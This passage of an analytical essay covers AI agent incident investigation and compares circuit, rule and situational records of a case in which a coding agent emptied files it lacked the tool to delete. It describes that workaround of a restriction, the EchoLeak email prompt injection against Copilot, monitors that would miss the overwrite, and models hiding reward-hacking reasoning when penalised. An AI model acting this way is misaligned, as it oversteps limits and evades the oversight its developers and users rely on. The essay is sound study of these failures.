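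The search for a circuit was less successful, and the best combination of changes to the network's components corrected 8.9% of invented actions. The agent also relied on different information at different steps. Scrambling the list changed its choice when the list was the only source, but in about half of the valid steps the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its own history.

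One of their tests is close to the case of the missing deletion tool. When the researchers took the agent's chosen valid action off the list, the agent invented an action in only 38% of cases. So even for one model on one kind of task, losing the preferred option usually didn't produce the failure. The lesson "agents invent actions when their first choice is missing" would need to include that figure.

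*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns against overgeneralising interpretations, particularly by assuming that a mechanism inside a model mirrors one in the scientific field the model deals with. It recommends treating such mechanisms as sources of hypotheses that researchers must test independently.

### What organisations use now

Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from databases of news articles and voluntary reports, and Ezell and colleagues point out that these rarely contain what an investigator needs. In their example, the same self-driving vehicle has two accidents, one after it brakes unexpectedly and one after it misreads a stop sign. A database could record both as collisions with similar injuries, and its users would not learn that the two problems need different fixes.

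Their proposed framework would record more about how widely a lesson applies. An incident report should give the exact version of the model and system, the tools and their versions, and settings such as how randomly the model picks words. Developers should keep complete logs and a record of what changed between versions, including training data, feedback and scaffolding. Readers could then check whether a finding about one version is likely to apply to another.

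Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify contributing factors, but they could not tell whether the system had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. This is the same kind of ambiguity as in the case of the emptied files, and they ask for the model's reasoning and full logs to resolve it.

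Other researchers concentrate on the transcripts. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 565 descriptions from research papers to develop a shared vocabulary for what agents do. It has 10 kinds of action, such as planning, retrieving and evaluating, which divide into 46 and then 120 narrower ones. Two of the researchers labelled 20 new sentences, and their agreement was 0.87 for the broad categories and 0.72 for the next level, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's labels agreed with the main human coder's at 0.74 and 0.71. Twenty sentences is a small test, and sentences from papers are tidier than an agent's log.

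Gao and colleagues then used an automated tool to describe 100 transcripts from each of three agents. Two of the agents, SWE-Agent and HyperAgent, fix software problems. Carrying out actions made up 29.5% of SWE-Agent's labelled passages and reasoning 15.7%. For HyperAgent, the shares were 17.3% and 24.0%. The two agents worked on different samples of problems, which may explain some of the difference. Profiles like these help a team see, for example, that an agent rarely checks its work, but they only count kinds of action, so a team can't learn from them why the agent took any one action.

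Probes can add information from before the action. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), both at the bank Barclays, trained two probes on the features of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, open models from OpenAI and Google. The first estimates whether the next step requires a tool, and the second whether the tool call will carry low, medium or high risk. The first gave a stronger signal and was less sensitive to a change of dataset. Probes on the raw activations predicted better than those on features, but Tatsat and Shater prefer features because an auditor can see which ones triggered a warning.

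To see whether those features mattered, they set the top ones to zero and reran the probe. This tests what the probe relies on, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show what the model relied on when it chose its action.

Their monitor would probably have missed the emptied files. It counts a step as correct tool use if the task required a tool and the agent called one, so overwriting a file would count even if the agent needed a different tool and used the one it had. The monitor might also rate emptying a file as medium risk, the tier for limited write operations, along with thousands of ordinary edits.

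Investigators also infer agents' motives, as the evaluation organisation METR did in its August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool incident data and to encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims. They also expect records of past losses to go out of date quickly because the systems change so fast. An insurer that asked for situational accounts, including the system's version and how often it behaved that way, would at least know which of its old cases still applied.

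### Three records of the emptied files

An organisation could record the episode as a circuit, a broken rule or a situation. Much of each record below is invented, to make it as good as its kind could reasonably be.

In this example circuit for version 1, features for a missing tool and for a file that must be removed excite a feature for writing empty content. A feature for guilt and shame is active and weakly opposes it. When the features for the missing tool are removed, the model empties the file in 6 of 50 reruns instead of 43. Anthropic reported only that the guilt feature was active, and the rest is invented.

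An explanation can name a rule that the action broke, as in "The agent got round a restriction by emptying files that it had no permission to delete. Category: overeagerness." The rule and the category are invented. Anthropic described the missing tool as an implied restriction, but reported no explicit rule against emptying files.

An explanation in terms of the situation might read: "The task required deleting files, but a bug had removed the deletion tool. The agent was trying to finish the change, noticed that it could not delete the files, and therefore emptied them. It emptied them in 43 of 50 reruns without the tool, in 1 of 50 with the tool, and in 5 of 50 without the tool but with an instruction to stop and report missing tools. The explanation was tested on version 1, and only on coding tasks." The task, the bug and the emptied files come from Anthropic. The agent's aim and its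 noticing are inferences, and the figures and version number are invented.

| | Tool team | Another company using version 1 | Trainers of version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Can set an alarm, if it has access to the activations | Can do little unless the developer offers the alarm as a service | Can look for the same features and test them again |
| Broken rule | Can block commands that write empty files | Can add the rule to its own instructions | Can reward obedience to the rule |
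| Situation | Can restore the tool and look for other tasks that lack one | Can compare its tasks with its tools, add the instruction and rerun the test | Can repair the scenario and add others in which the right response is to report the problem |

Suppose the other company runs an agent that tidies customer records and has deliberately withheld the power to delete them. Its engineers can see from the record of the situation that they have the same arrangement, a task that may call for deletion and no tool for it, and that the agent might blank out a customer's details. They can check by running 50 trials on test data, though they shouldn't expect the figure of 43, since their tasks are outside the stated range. The rule alone would not have told them when to expect trouble, and they can't see the circuit, although their copy of the model contains it.

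Blocking empty files also has drawbacks for the tool team. Programmers sometimes need an empty file, and an agent trying to finish the change might write a file containing only a space instead.

The trainers have the most to gain from the circuit and the most ways to misuse it. The features may have different effects in version 2, so they would have to repeat the steering tests before relying on them. They might also be tempted to train the model until the guilt feature stays inactive. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found by monitoring features, but it never used feature activity directly as a training signal. A network trained on that signal could learn to empty files without activating the feature, and the trainers would lose their warning. Ezell and colleagues cite a similar result for written reasoning, where penalising models for thinking about reward hacking can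 lead them to hide it.

The situational record doesn't show whether the model took the missing tool for an accident or a prohibition. The trainers need to know this, though the other readers mostly don't. If the model took it for a prohibition, rewarding the run may have weakened version 2's respect for other restrictions. The trainers could check by training two copies from the same starting point, one with episodes like this and one without, and then testing whether each respects a set of explicit restrictions. That would take far more work than restoring a tool, but it would test the claim about training directly, whatever the guilt feature represents.
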